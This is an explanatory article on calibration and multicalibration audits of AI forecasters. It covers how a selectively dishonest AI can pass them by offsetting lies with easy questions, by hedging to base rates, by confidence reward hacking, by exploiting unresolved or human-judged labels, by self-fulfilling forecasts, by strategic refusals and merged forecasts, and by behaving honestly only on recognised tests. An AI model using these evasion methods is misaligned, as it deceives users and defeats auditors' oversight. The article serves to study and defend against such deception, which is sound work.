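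Existing calibration measures can reward a forecaster for stating probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, a certain no and a certain yes. An honest forecaster states 50%, 0% and 100%, and usually has some calibration error because the coin flips rarely split exactly evenly. A dishonest forecaster also states 50% for the coin flip. If it comes up yes, the forecaster states 50% for the certain no, and if it comes up no, the forecaster states 50% for the certain yes. Exactly half of the outcomes forecast at 50% are then yes, so the calibration error is zero, although a third of the forecasts are wrong by 50 points.

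The table gives the results for total error over T forecasts. For the measures that fail, it shows the errors in an example where honest forecasts score badly.

| Measure | Honest forecaster | Best dishonest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Grows in proportion to T | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | Grows at least as √T | 0 |
| U-calibration (the largest regret of any user who trusts the forecasts) | Grows at least as √T | Stays bounded |
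| Brier score and other proper scores | Always the lowest possible | No better than honest |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Within a constant factor of the lowest possible | No better than that factor allows |

The Brier score is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration alone. Someone who correctly predicts a 50% chance of heads on every flip of a fair coin has an average Brier score of 0.25 no matter how many flips there are, whereas a calibration measure should approach zero as the flips accumulate.

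Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the measure in the last row as a replacement. It takes a random subset of about half the forecasts, computes the smooth calibration error on that subset, and averages the result over all possible subsets. Smooth calibration error pools errors at neighbouring stated values. Forecasters can't know which of their past errors will count, so they gain little by offsetting them.

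Qiao and Zhao (2025) proved in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that a calibration measure cannot be truthful if it also gives low error to correct forecasts of coin flips and limits the regret of every user who acts on the forecasts. A tiny change in a forecast can switch a user's best action, and a forecaster can exploit the points where this happens. The conflict largely disappears if small random variations affect the true probabilities, because forecasts then rarely fall exactly on one of those points.

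### Rewarding base-rate answers

Calibration error can reward an AI for discarding information even when the AI must answer every question before it learns any outcome, and so can't offset past errors. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the questions' true probabilities are spread randomly between one third and two thirds. An AI that reports these probabilities honestly states a different value for each question, so expected calibration error (ECE) compares each value with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least 1/3. If the AI instead states 50% for every question, its error shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

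Replacing all of an AI's answers with their average cannot raise the measured expected calibration error (ECE), whatever the outcomes, because errors in opposite directions then cancel. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for smooth calibration error and other known measures. Rewarding low calibration error therefore encourages an AI to answer with the base rate.

Sorting answers into bins reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that with n answers in m bins, honest answers have a sampling error of about √(m/n), compared with √(1/n) for a constant answer. With 1,000 questions, ten bins and true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the expected measured error is about 0.032 for honest answers and 0.010 for stating 50% every time.

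A developer creates the same pressure just by choosing the model with the lowest calibration error. Lu and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on different subsets of the same data. With the usual measure of calibration error, the relationship between that error and prediction quality reversed when they changed the number of bins from 2,000 to five.

Hartline and colleagues' alternative is truthful when the AI gives all its answers in advance. It picks a random boundary between 0 and 1 and sorts the answers into those below the boundary and those above it. In each of the two bins it adds up the differences between answers and outcomes and squares the sum. The score is the total of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all boundaries. If pᵢ is the true probability for question i, then

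expected score = score with each outcome replaced by pᵢ + (1/T²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is zero for honest answers. The AI can't affect the second, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the AI sorts its answers. In an ordinary binned error, the weight of each bin's noise depends on how many answers the bin contains, so the AI can reduce the noise by moving answers between bins.

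The guarantee no longer holds when the AI learns earlier outcomes before it answers. In the opening example, the AI has seen nine outcomes before it answers the tenth question, and this score averages 0.0234 if it answers honestly and 0.0130 if it falsely answers 50%.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that when forecasters get feedback on earlier outcomes, no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. Their simplest example has n fair coin flips followed by n certain yeses. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every flip comes up no. If that happens, an honest forecaster's record contains n forecasts of 50% that all turned out to be no. A dishonest forecaster can keep saying 50% for the certain yeses and end with a record that looks perfectly calibrated, so a measure that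 depends only on how often each forecast and outcome occur together must give the dishonest record the lower error. The general proof also covers measures that depend on the order of forecasts and outcomes.

Such opportunities can be extremely rare, so measures can come very close to truthfulness. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance errors from the smooth calibration error and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Under the resulting measure, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows.

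### The price of a lie

The Brier score penalises every misstatement, but averaging over many questions can make the penalty very small. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the selectively dishonest AI's score is 0.072 worse than the honest AI's. Suppose the 100 sensitive questions and the 800 easy ones that offset them are instead part of a set of 100,000, and both AIs answer the other 99,100 honestly. The difference between their scores is then only 0.00072. A developer choosing between two versions of an AI by Brier score would prefer the dishonest one if its average squared error on the other questions were just 0.001 lower.

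The developer can restore the penalty by computing a Brier score for each group and averaging the scores with equal weight. If the groups are the sensitive questions, the easy ones and all the others, the lie raises their scores by 0.64, 0.01 and 0, which makes the average about 0.217 worse. This penalty is 300 times as large as under the plain average, and it stays the same however rare the sensitive questions become. Honesty still minimises the expected score, because the weighting only multiplies each question's squared error by a fixed positive number.

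The weights on errors must not depend on the outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that evaluating forecasts only on extreme events encourages forecasters to exaggerate the chance of those events. Suppose a developer counts squared errors nine times as heavily when the answer is yes. If the true chance is q, the best-scoring answer on average is 9q/(9q + 1 − q), so an AI that knows the chance is 10% gets its best expected score by stating 50%.

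Rewarding low multicalibration error would have a different effect from rewarding good group-wise Brier scores. If all ten questions in the opening example belong to the same group, the false 50% lowers that group's calibration error just as it lowered the overall error. Hartline and colleagues note that squaring the total error within sets of questions fixed in advance gives a truthful score. But like multiaccuracy, this score depends only on averages, so an AI could swap high and low probabilities within a set without changing the score.

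Scoring each group separately takes more data, because a small group's score depends on few outcomes. Suppose an AI states 80% for sensitive questions whose true probability is 90%. Its expected squared error is only 0.01 higher per question than if it had stated 90%, while the difference between the two answers' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.06. The developer needs 144 sensitive questions before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If one question in 1,000 is sensitive, the developer needs about 144,000 questions in total, unless they deliberately collect more sensitive ones.

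Giving a large weight to such a small group also makes individual training updates erratic. If the developer updates the AI after every 1,000 questions, about 37% of these batches contain no sensitive question, and about as many contain exactly one. The answer to one in ten sensitive questions is no. When such a question is the only sensitive one in its batch, the AI gets a higher reward for falsely stating a 10% chance of yes than for honestly stating 90%. Over many batches, the honest answer still gets the higher reward.

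### Training language models on Brier scores

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the model no reason to admit uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence q after each answer and used the reward

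c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

Without the first term, a model could receive the highest possible reward, 0, by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If it instead gave an answer with probability p of being correct and stated its confidence honestly, its expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 when p is 60%.

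In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that the Brier term is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. If its weight is twice as large, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 50%. The model then does better with a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer is more likely wrong than right. Damani and colleagues had found no clear evidence of this behaviour when they tried rewards that allow it, but Tan and colleagues report that it occurred on some questions in practical datasets.

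Lu and colleagues found a related flaw in measures that check only the confidence in a predictor's preferred answer. The predictor can lower its measured error by naming a different answer. Their correction adds a small penalty for wrong answers, which turns p(1 − p) into 1 − p², where p is the probability that the named answer is correct. The predictor then does best, once again, by naming the answer most likely to be correct.

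Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They also tested it on six other sets of questions. The classifier in the table is a second language model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were correct.

| | HotpotQA: correct | ECE | Brier score | Other sets: correct | ECE | Brier score |
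|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for correctness, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Rewarded for correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. A model that was right on 63% of questions and always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37.

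The Brier reward fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from matching average confidence to average accuracy. Stating 62.1% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.235, compared with the trained model's 0.21. On the other question sets, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 points on average.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) later refined the reward by asking the model for its confidence both before it reasons and after it answers. Training compares the first number with the share of several attempts at the same question that succeed, and the second with whether the particular answer was correct. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE was 52.5% lower than with the best method that asks only once, and its accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the best accuracy.

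*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses a reward based on agreement between repeated answers. It finds that without a correctness term, this reward favours varied and mostly wrong answers while the model is still weak. The method therefore starts with a low weight on calibration and raises it as correct answers become common.

None of these studies rewards calibration separately for each topic or other group of questions. Finlay and colleagues use a "group-wise" target, but each of their groups consists of repeated attempts at one question. It therefore appears to be an open question whether a Brier reward computed separately for each group of questions would work in training.

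### Correcting answers from outside

A developer can avoid these incentives by freezing the model after training and correcting its probabilities with a separate rule. The corrected probabilities don't affect the model's reward, so training doesn't reward hedging that would improve them. Damani and colleagues' classifier worked this way. It achieved most of the improvement on HotpotQA, but it did worse than the Brier reward on the other datasets and required running a second large model.

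When questions arrive in sequence, forecasts can be corrected from outside without any training. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) replaces each forecast with the share of yes outcomes on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same value. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least its miscalibration term, the average squared gap between forecasts and observed rates, whatever the outcomes. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) describes the aim as preserving the forecaster's expertise, which the calibrated strategies in the previous section lack.

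Like ordinary recalibration, calibeating can't improve the selectively dishonest AI's score of 0.106. But if the developer keeps separate records for sensitive questions and all others, the corrected forecast for the sensitive questions moves towards 90%, and the score approaches the honest AI's 0.034.

However, the corrected score would be a poor reward. With a long enough record, an AI that always stated 10% when it meant 90%, and 90% when it meant 10%, would receive the same corrected forecasts as an honest one. Its reward would depend on how well it sorted the questions, so the probabilities it gave users could differ from the ones it meant. The developer therefore has to keep the corrected probabilities out of training.

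## Can an AI that knows the truth still mislead on selected questions?

An AI that knows the truth can misstate selected questions and still pass a multicalibration test, but the test limits how many it can misstate and by how much. The limit comes from weighting errors by group size, as it did for base-rate answers. Suppose an AI gives one value to a whole group with a share m of all questions, and that value is d away from the group's true rate. With tolerance ε, the AI passes only if

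m · d ≤ ε

For ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Size of the misstatement | Largest share of questions |
|---|---|
| 80 points | 1.25% |
| 40 points | 2.5% |
| 20 points | 5% |
| 10 points | 10% |

An AI that answers a million questions a day could therefore misstate 12,500 of them by 80 points.

The limit applies to each group separately, so an AI can misstate many small groups at once. Suppose 40 topics are of equal size, and the rate of yes is 90% in half of them and 10% in the other half. An AI that states 50% for everything misses the true rate by 40 percentage points in every topic. But its weighted error in each topic is only 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.01, and it is perfectly calibrated overall. If the auditor adds a group that combines the 20 topics with the high rate, the error on that group is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A long list of narrow groups therefore gives little protection unless the auditor also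 includes broad ones or sets a much smaller tolerance.

### Groups that match only roughly

The auditor's groups don't have to match the misstated questions exactly. The selectively dishonest AI states a 10% chance of yes both on the 100 sensitive questions, where 90% of the answers are yes, and on the 800 easy ones, where none are. In a group made up of all the sensitive questions and 100 easy ones, 90 of the 200 answers are yes, or 45%. That is 35 points above the stated 10%, and the group is a fifth of all questions, so the weighted error is 0.07, compared with 0.08 for the sensitive questions alone.

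Each sensitive question adds 0.8 to the group's total understatement, and each easy question removes 0.1. The errors cancel when a group has eight easy questions for every sensitive one. If every topic, including medicine and law, has this ratio, the AI's average error is zero on each topic.

An AI that knows the auditor's groups could arrange this deliberately, but it needs other questions in the same group to offset each lie. To state 10% where the truth is 90%, it needs eight questions whose answer is certainly no, and it must state 10% for those too. A milder lie needs fewer of these questions. If the AI states 50% instead, four of them offset five lies. In a group where the true rate is 90% for every question, no question can offset a lie, so only lies within the tolerance can pass.

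Sometimes the auditor can only guess which cases belong to a group. Hospitals, for example, may be unable to share patients' race for privacy reasons. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study auditors who use a proxy, a rule that guesses membership from other information. Let r be the share of all cases that the proxy puts on the wrong side, and B the predictor's Brier score. Then

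error on the true group ≤ error on the proxy group + min(r, √(B·r))

Suppose a proxy for the sensitive questions misses five of the 100 and wrongly includes five others, so r is 0.01. If the dishonest AI had an error of at most 0.005 on the proxy group, its error on the sensitive questions would be at most 0.015. Those questions make up a tenth of all questions, so the average gap on them would be at most 15 points.

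A rough proxy guarantees much less. The group of 100 sensitive and 100 easy questions misclassifies a tenth of all questions, so even a perfect result on it would permit an error of 0.1 on the sensitive ones. That is the largest error possible, because sensitive questions make up a tenth of the total. This proxy did reveal the lie, but an auditor cannot rely on one this rough. Bharti and colleagues also show that correcting a predictor on the proxy groups lowers the upper bound on error for the true groups.

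### Hidden or very small sets

An AI could choose which questions to misstate using a rule that nobody else can compute, such as one that depends on a secret key, so that the selection looks random to any auditor. But lies usually serve a purpose, which gives the misstated questions something in common. Suppose the AI secretly picks half of the sensitive questions, states 10% on those and gives an honest 90% on the rest. Among the sensitive questions with a stated 10%, the rate of yes is still 90%, a gap of 0.8. If these are 5% of all questions, the weighted error is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. An auditor who can recognise sensitive questions can find this error without knowing the secret rule. It therefore makes sense to define groups by who would gain from a false answer, for example all questions about products of the company that runs the AI.

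Very small sets are a separate problem. Derhake and colleagues point out that a sufficiently rare group would never appear in a realistic audit sample, however large the error on that group. If the auditor already suspects a particular set, the best response is to collect questions from it and test them separately. Those questions then make up 100% of the sample, so a tolerance of 0.01 permits a gap of only one percentage point. Measuring a rate near 90% with a standard error of half a point takes about 3,600 outcomes, but ten are enough to reveal a lie of 80 points.

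### Outcomes that nobody learns

Calibration compares probabilities with outcomes, so nobody can check it on questions that never resolve, such as whether a rejected policy would have worked or whether a program contains a back door that no one has found.

Sometimes people never learn an outcome because they acted on the AI's answer. If a lender rejects every applicant whom the AI gives a 10% chance of repaying, nobody learns how many of them would have repaid. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) mentions this difficulty, known as the selective labels problem. A dishonest AI could exploit it by lying only when the lie would lead to rejection. The lender's repayment records would then cover only applicants to whom the AI honestly gave high probabilities.

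The lender can respond by granting loans to a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If it makes ten such loans and nine are repaid, that is enough to discredit the stated 10%. Similarly, an auditor can pay to settle a random sample of questions that would otherwise stay open. The auditor should draw the sample after the AI has answered, because an AI that could predict which questions would be settled might be honest only on those. Neither multicalibration nor outcome indistinguishability offers a check on a question that nobody can settle.

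### Labels that record what people believe

When a question has no outcome to observe, developers often ask people to judge the right answer. Suppose the judges share a misconception about the sensitive questions and mark only ten of the 100 as yes, although the correct answer is yes for 90. The honest AI, which states 90%, appears to have a weighted error of 0.08, and patching would change its answers on these questions to 10%. An AI that told people what they already believe, by stating 10% on the sensitive questions, and was honest on all others would pass the multicalibration test perfectly.

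Random mistakes by judges do less damage than a shared misconception. If judges mark each answer wrongly 10% of the time, a true rate of 90% appears as 82%, and an auditor who knows the judges' error rate can work back to 90%. The auditor can't correct for that misconception, because nobody knows it is there.

The general problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, is how to get an AI to report what it knows when people can't fully check its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of model that Christiano and others distinguished in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents as true. A "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers on questions that the judge gets right.

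In their mathematical analysis *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. A sufficiently capable AI with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding its true answers would also reward honesty. But if the evaluators make mistakes in a pattern that an AI can learn, every AI that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances predicts the evaluators' verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs.

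The best response is to use events or measurements instead of opinions wherever they can settle the question, and to spend more on labelling a small sample well. Researchers are also looking for ways around the evaluators' limits. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports some success in getting a model to disclose tendencies hidden in its ordinary answers.

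### Questions unlike those checked

Even perfect labels cover only the questions that somebody could label. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from snippets that a human engineer has labelled without mistakes. An AI that states whether the code is correct and one that states what the engineer would say give the same answers on all these snippets. They differ only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where users most need the AI's help.

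Friedl and colleagues prove that training based on behaviour alone cannot, in general, resolve this ambiguity. If the evaluators would make mistakes on any question outside the training set, and the training method doesn't favour one AI over another when both do equally well on the training questions, it may produce the one that imitates the evaluators. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings.

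A change in the mix of questions can invalidate an audit, even if each question is of a familiar kind. Suppose the selectively dishonest AI has passed an audit on topics with eight easy questions for every sensitive one. A user who asks equal numbers of each is told 10% every time, but the correct answer is yes for 45% of the questions. The effect is limited if only the sizes of the auditor's groups change. For example, a group that grows from 10% to 50% of all questions, with the same mix inside it, has five times its earlier weighted error. But the audit does not limit the error if the mix inside the group changes. Auditors can reduce this risk by sampling questions from actual use, which also prevents an AI from being honest only when it recognises a test.

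### Answers that change the outcome

An AI can also make a false statement come true. Suppose people trust an AI so much that a bank's chance of failing matches whatever the AI forecasts. If it forecasts 5%, few depositors withdraw their money and 5% of such banks fail. If it forecasts 80%, most depositors withdraw their money and 80% fail. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated on every group, and an AI trying to make banks fail could choose the second.

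*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that when predictions influence outcomes, a predictor can pass every test of multicalibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the bank example, if the AI states a 50% chance of failure for every bank, each bank's fate becomes a coin flip and the Brier score is 0.25. If it states 0%, no bank fails and the score is zero. In both cases the outcomes behave like draws from the stated probabilities, so someone who sees only the record may think the AI is a good forecaster with no influence. Rewarding the AI for a low Brier score doesn't guide it to the better outcome, because stating 100% and making every bank fail also scores zero.

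A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) found that multiaccuracy extends easily to settings where forecasts change outcomes, but that a direct translation of multicalibration becomes exponentially more complex as the number of possible predictions grows. Perdomo later showed that a randomised predictor can be multicalibrated in these settings, often with no more data than usual.

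van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe how this could happen in medicine without any dishonesty. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because it has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate and treats only patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model separates short from long survival even better than before.

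Suppose radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours but leaves it at 70% for those with slow-growing ones. While everyone received treatment, the correct forecasts were 40% and 70%. Under the new policy, survival in the first group falls to 20%, and a calibration check would detect that the 40% forecast is no longer calibrated. If the developer then makes the usual repair and resets the forecast to 20%, the model is multicalibrated on both groups, but the harmful policy stays in place.

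van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, if the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. It can be calibrated both times only if using it changed no group's outcomes. A model that saves lives should often lose accuracy, because patients with a poor forecast do better than it predicted.

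To detect an AI's influence on outcomes, people need some outcomes that its answers didn't affect. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes discuss a training method that hides a small random share of the AI's answers until the outcomes are known and trains the AI only on those. An auditor could also compare outcomes for hidden and public answers. For example, the AI might give each of many banks an 80% chance of failing. If 80% fail when the forecast is public but only 5% fail when it is hidden, publishing the forecasts is causing most of the failures.

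The method is slow and expensive, and it can fail. People who don't get an answer are likely to ask again in other words, and the reply to the second question can then affect the outcome of the first. The method can also fail when there are several AIs, because each may hide its own answer while people act on another's, so the AIs can still settle on a self-fulfilling prediction.

### Refusing to answer

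If an AI may decline questions, it can mislead without stating a false probability. It could answer the easy questions and toss-ups honestly and refuse all the sensitive ones, and every probability it stated would be calibrated on every group. An AI that knew the outcomes could answer only the ten sensitive questions where the answer is no. It would correctly state 0% each time, but users would conclude that the answer to such questions is never yes.

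*Confidential Guardian* (2025) examines institutions that artificially lower a model's confidence on chosen cases so that declining those cases looks prudent. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the example of a lender that hides discrimination in this way. A calibration audit can detect the resulting underconfidence, but only if the auditor's data include the affected cases.

The simplest fix is to require a probability for every question in the audit, even if users see a refusal. If that isn't possible, the auditor can treat each refusal as if the AI had stated the base rate. An AI that refuses all the sensitive questions is then scored as if it had answered 14% on questions where the actual rate is 90%, which gives a weighted error of 0.076.

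### Withheld knowledge looks like ignorance

Even if all these conditions hold, an AI can still pass while withholding part of what it knows. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, illustrate this with weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%. An expert who knows this should forecast an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. They compare three forecasters over the same ten days, five of them rainy.

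| Forecaster | Stated values | Rain at the higher value | Rain at the lower value | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% and 20% | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | Yes |
| Vague | 60% and 40% | 3 of 5 days | 2 of 5 days | Yes |
| Extreme | 100% and 0% | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | No |

The vague forecaster merges the two kinds of day under one forecast. If two thirds of the days that receive 60% have a true chance of rain of 80% and the rest have a true chance of 20%, it rains on 60% of them. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, an expert who knows the true probabilities can pass a calibration test only by forecasting truthfully or by merging in this way. Statisticians call the merged forecasts a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful ones. A calibrated AI therefore can't exaggerate overall, so it can't keep stating 95% if no question has a true probability above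 80%.

An AI can still steer people by merging alone. Suppose a shop's AI tells customers how likely a product is to suit them. The true chance is 80% for half of the products and 10% for the other half. A customer gains 1 from a suitable product, loses 1 on an unsuitable one, and buys if the stated chance is at least 50%. The shop wants to sell as much as possible, so its AI states 50% for all of the 80% products and three quarters of the 10% products, and states 10% for the rest.

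| The AI's forecasts | Customers who buy | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.30 |
| Merged, perfectly calibrated | 87.5% | 0 |
| Merged, with a calibration error of 0.01 | 90% | −0.02 |

The customers who hear 50% are right to believe it, since half of those products suit them. But the shop has deprived them of all the benefit of honest forecasts. The permitted calibration error adds little to this loss. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a self-interested forecaster would best use such permitted error. If its payoff depends only on how people respond to the forecasts, its best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report those in between accurately.

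Forecasters can use past data alone to find ways of merging that benefit them. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker standard, decision calibration, which compares forecasts and outcomes across all the cases where the forecast leads a user to take the same action. Users who trust such forecasts can't improve their results by consistently replacing one action with another. The paper's algorithm finds the forecasts that best serve the forecaster's aims while meeting this standard. Those aims needn't be bad. In one of the paper's examples, a government agency wants farmers to grow a variety of crops.

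The selectively dishonest AI's answers matched those of an honest forecaster who could recognise only a quarter of the bad products. Merged forecasts always match those of an honest forecaster with less information, so comparing answers with outcomes can't show whether an AI is hiding something or doesn't know it. An expert who knows nothing can also pass a calibration test, but Jain and Perchet find that a self-interested expert benefits from knowledge because it lets them choose which cases to merge.

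Multicalibration limits merging. If the auditor can recognise the bad products and makes them a group, the AI can no longer state 50% for most of them. But this only forces the AI to reveal roughly what the auditor could have learned from the groups and past outcomes. An AI that knows far more than its auditors can still withhold the rest, even though that extra knowledge is the main reason to consult it.

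### True answers that mislead

A patient asks whether a drug has succeeded in a clinical trial. The AI correctly answers yes with 100% confidence, but doesn't mention that the drug failed in four other trials. The patient is misled about a different question, whether the drug is likely to help. Yet if all the AI's answers are correct and given with 100% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on every group of questions. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't exclude this behavior either, because it covers only the question asked.

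An auditor can ask the AI the second question directly and check those answers for multicalibration. The auditor can also test what patients believe after reading the AI's answer. Suppose they put the drug's chance of helping them at 80% on average, but it helps 30% of them. The answer has misled them, even though it was true. People can also misread a fair answer, so the auditor would need to compare these patients with others randomly assigned a fuller answer.

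### Choosing among the remedies

Using a richer set of groups is usually the easiest improvement, because the amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups. An auditor can form groups from the AI's written reasoning, from the interests at stake, or from cases where two forecasters disagree, as in cross-calibration. These groups don't help with distinctions that only the AI can make.

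Dwork and colleagues recommend giving auditors query access, which can sometimes reveal whether an AI is hiding knowledge or lacks it. Suppose an AI gives a 10% chance that its maker's product is unsafe, but 90% when the auditor changes only the brand name. An AI that couldn't judge the product's safety would have no basis for the 90%. The auditor can make this comparison without outcome data, but must rule out that the brand itself is evidence about safety. An AI that recognises invented questions could also escape detection by answering them consistently.

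Experts help when they have information that the auditor's records lack. Alur and colleagues grouped patients so that no algorithm in a chosen class could predict the diagnosis well within a group, and then checked whether doctors' judgements could. When looking for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the doctors were no better than the algorithms on average, but they were more accurate than the best available algorithm for a subset of nearly 30% of patients.

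Alur and colleagues also prove a minimum improvement for a correction based on such judgements. Within each set, it lowers the average squared error below that of any algorithm in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, apart from a small error term. On the 900 questions to which the selectively dishonest AI answers 10%, an expert who can tell the sensitive questions from the easy ones reduces the error from 0.09 to 0.01. This is an improvement of 0.08, compared with the theorem's guarantee of about 0.03. The method corrects the answers but doesn't show whether the AI knew better, and it requires an expert who can tell the two kinds of question apart.

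Random selection prevents the AI from choosing which answers people check, but it doesn't replace the other remedies. In a random sample of all questions, the dishonest AI's errors cancel just as they do in the full set. Random checks are also inefficient if lies are rare. If one question in 1,000 is sensitive, the auditor has to settle about 10,000 random questions to include ten sensitive ones. If an expert or a classifier picks the questions and half its picks are sensitive, 20 checks are enough. Suppose the AI states 10% on all 20, and the answer to a sensitive question is yes 90% of the time. About nine answers will then be yes. If 10% were correct, the chance of nine or more would be less than one in 10,000.
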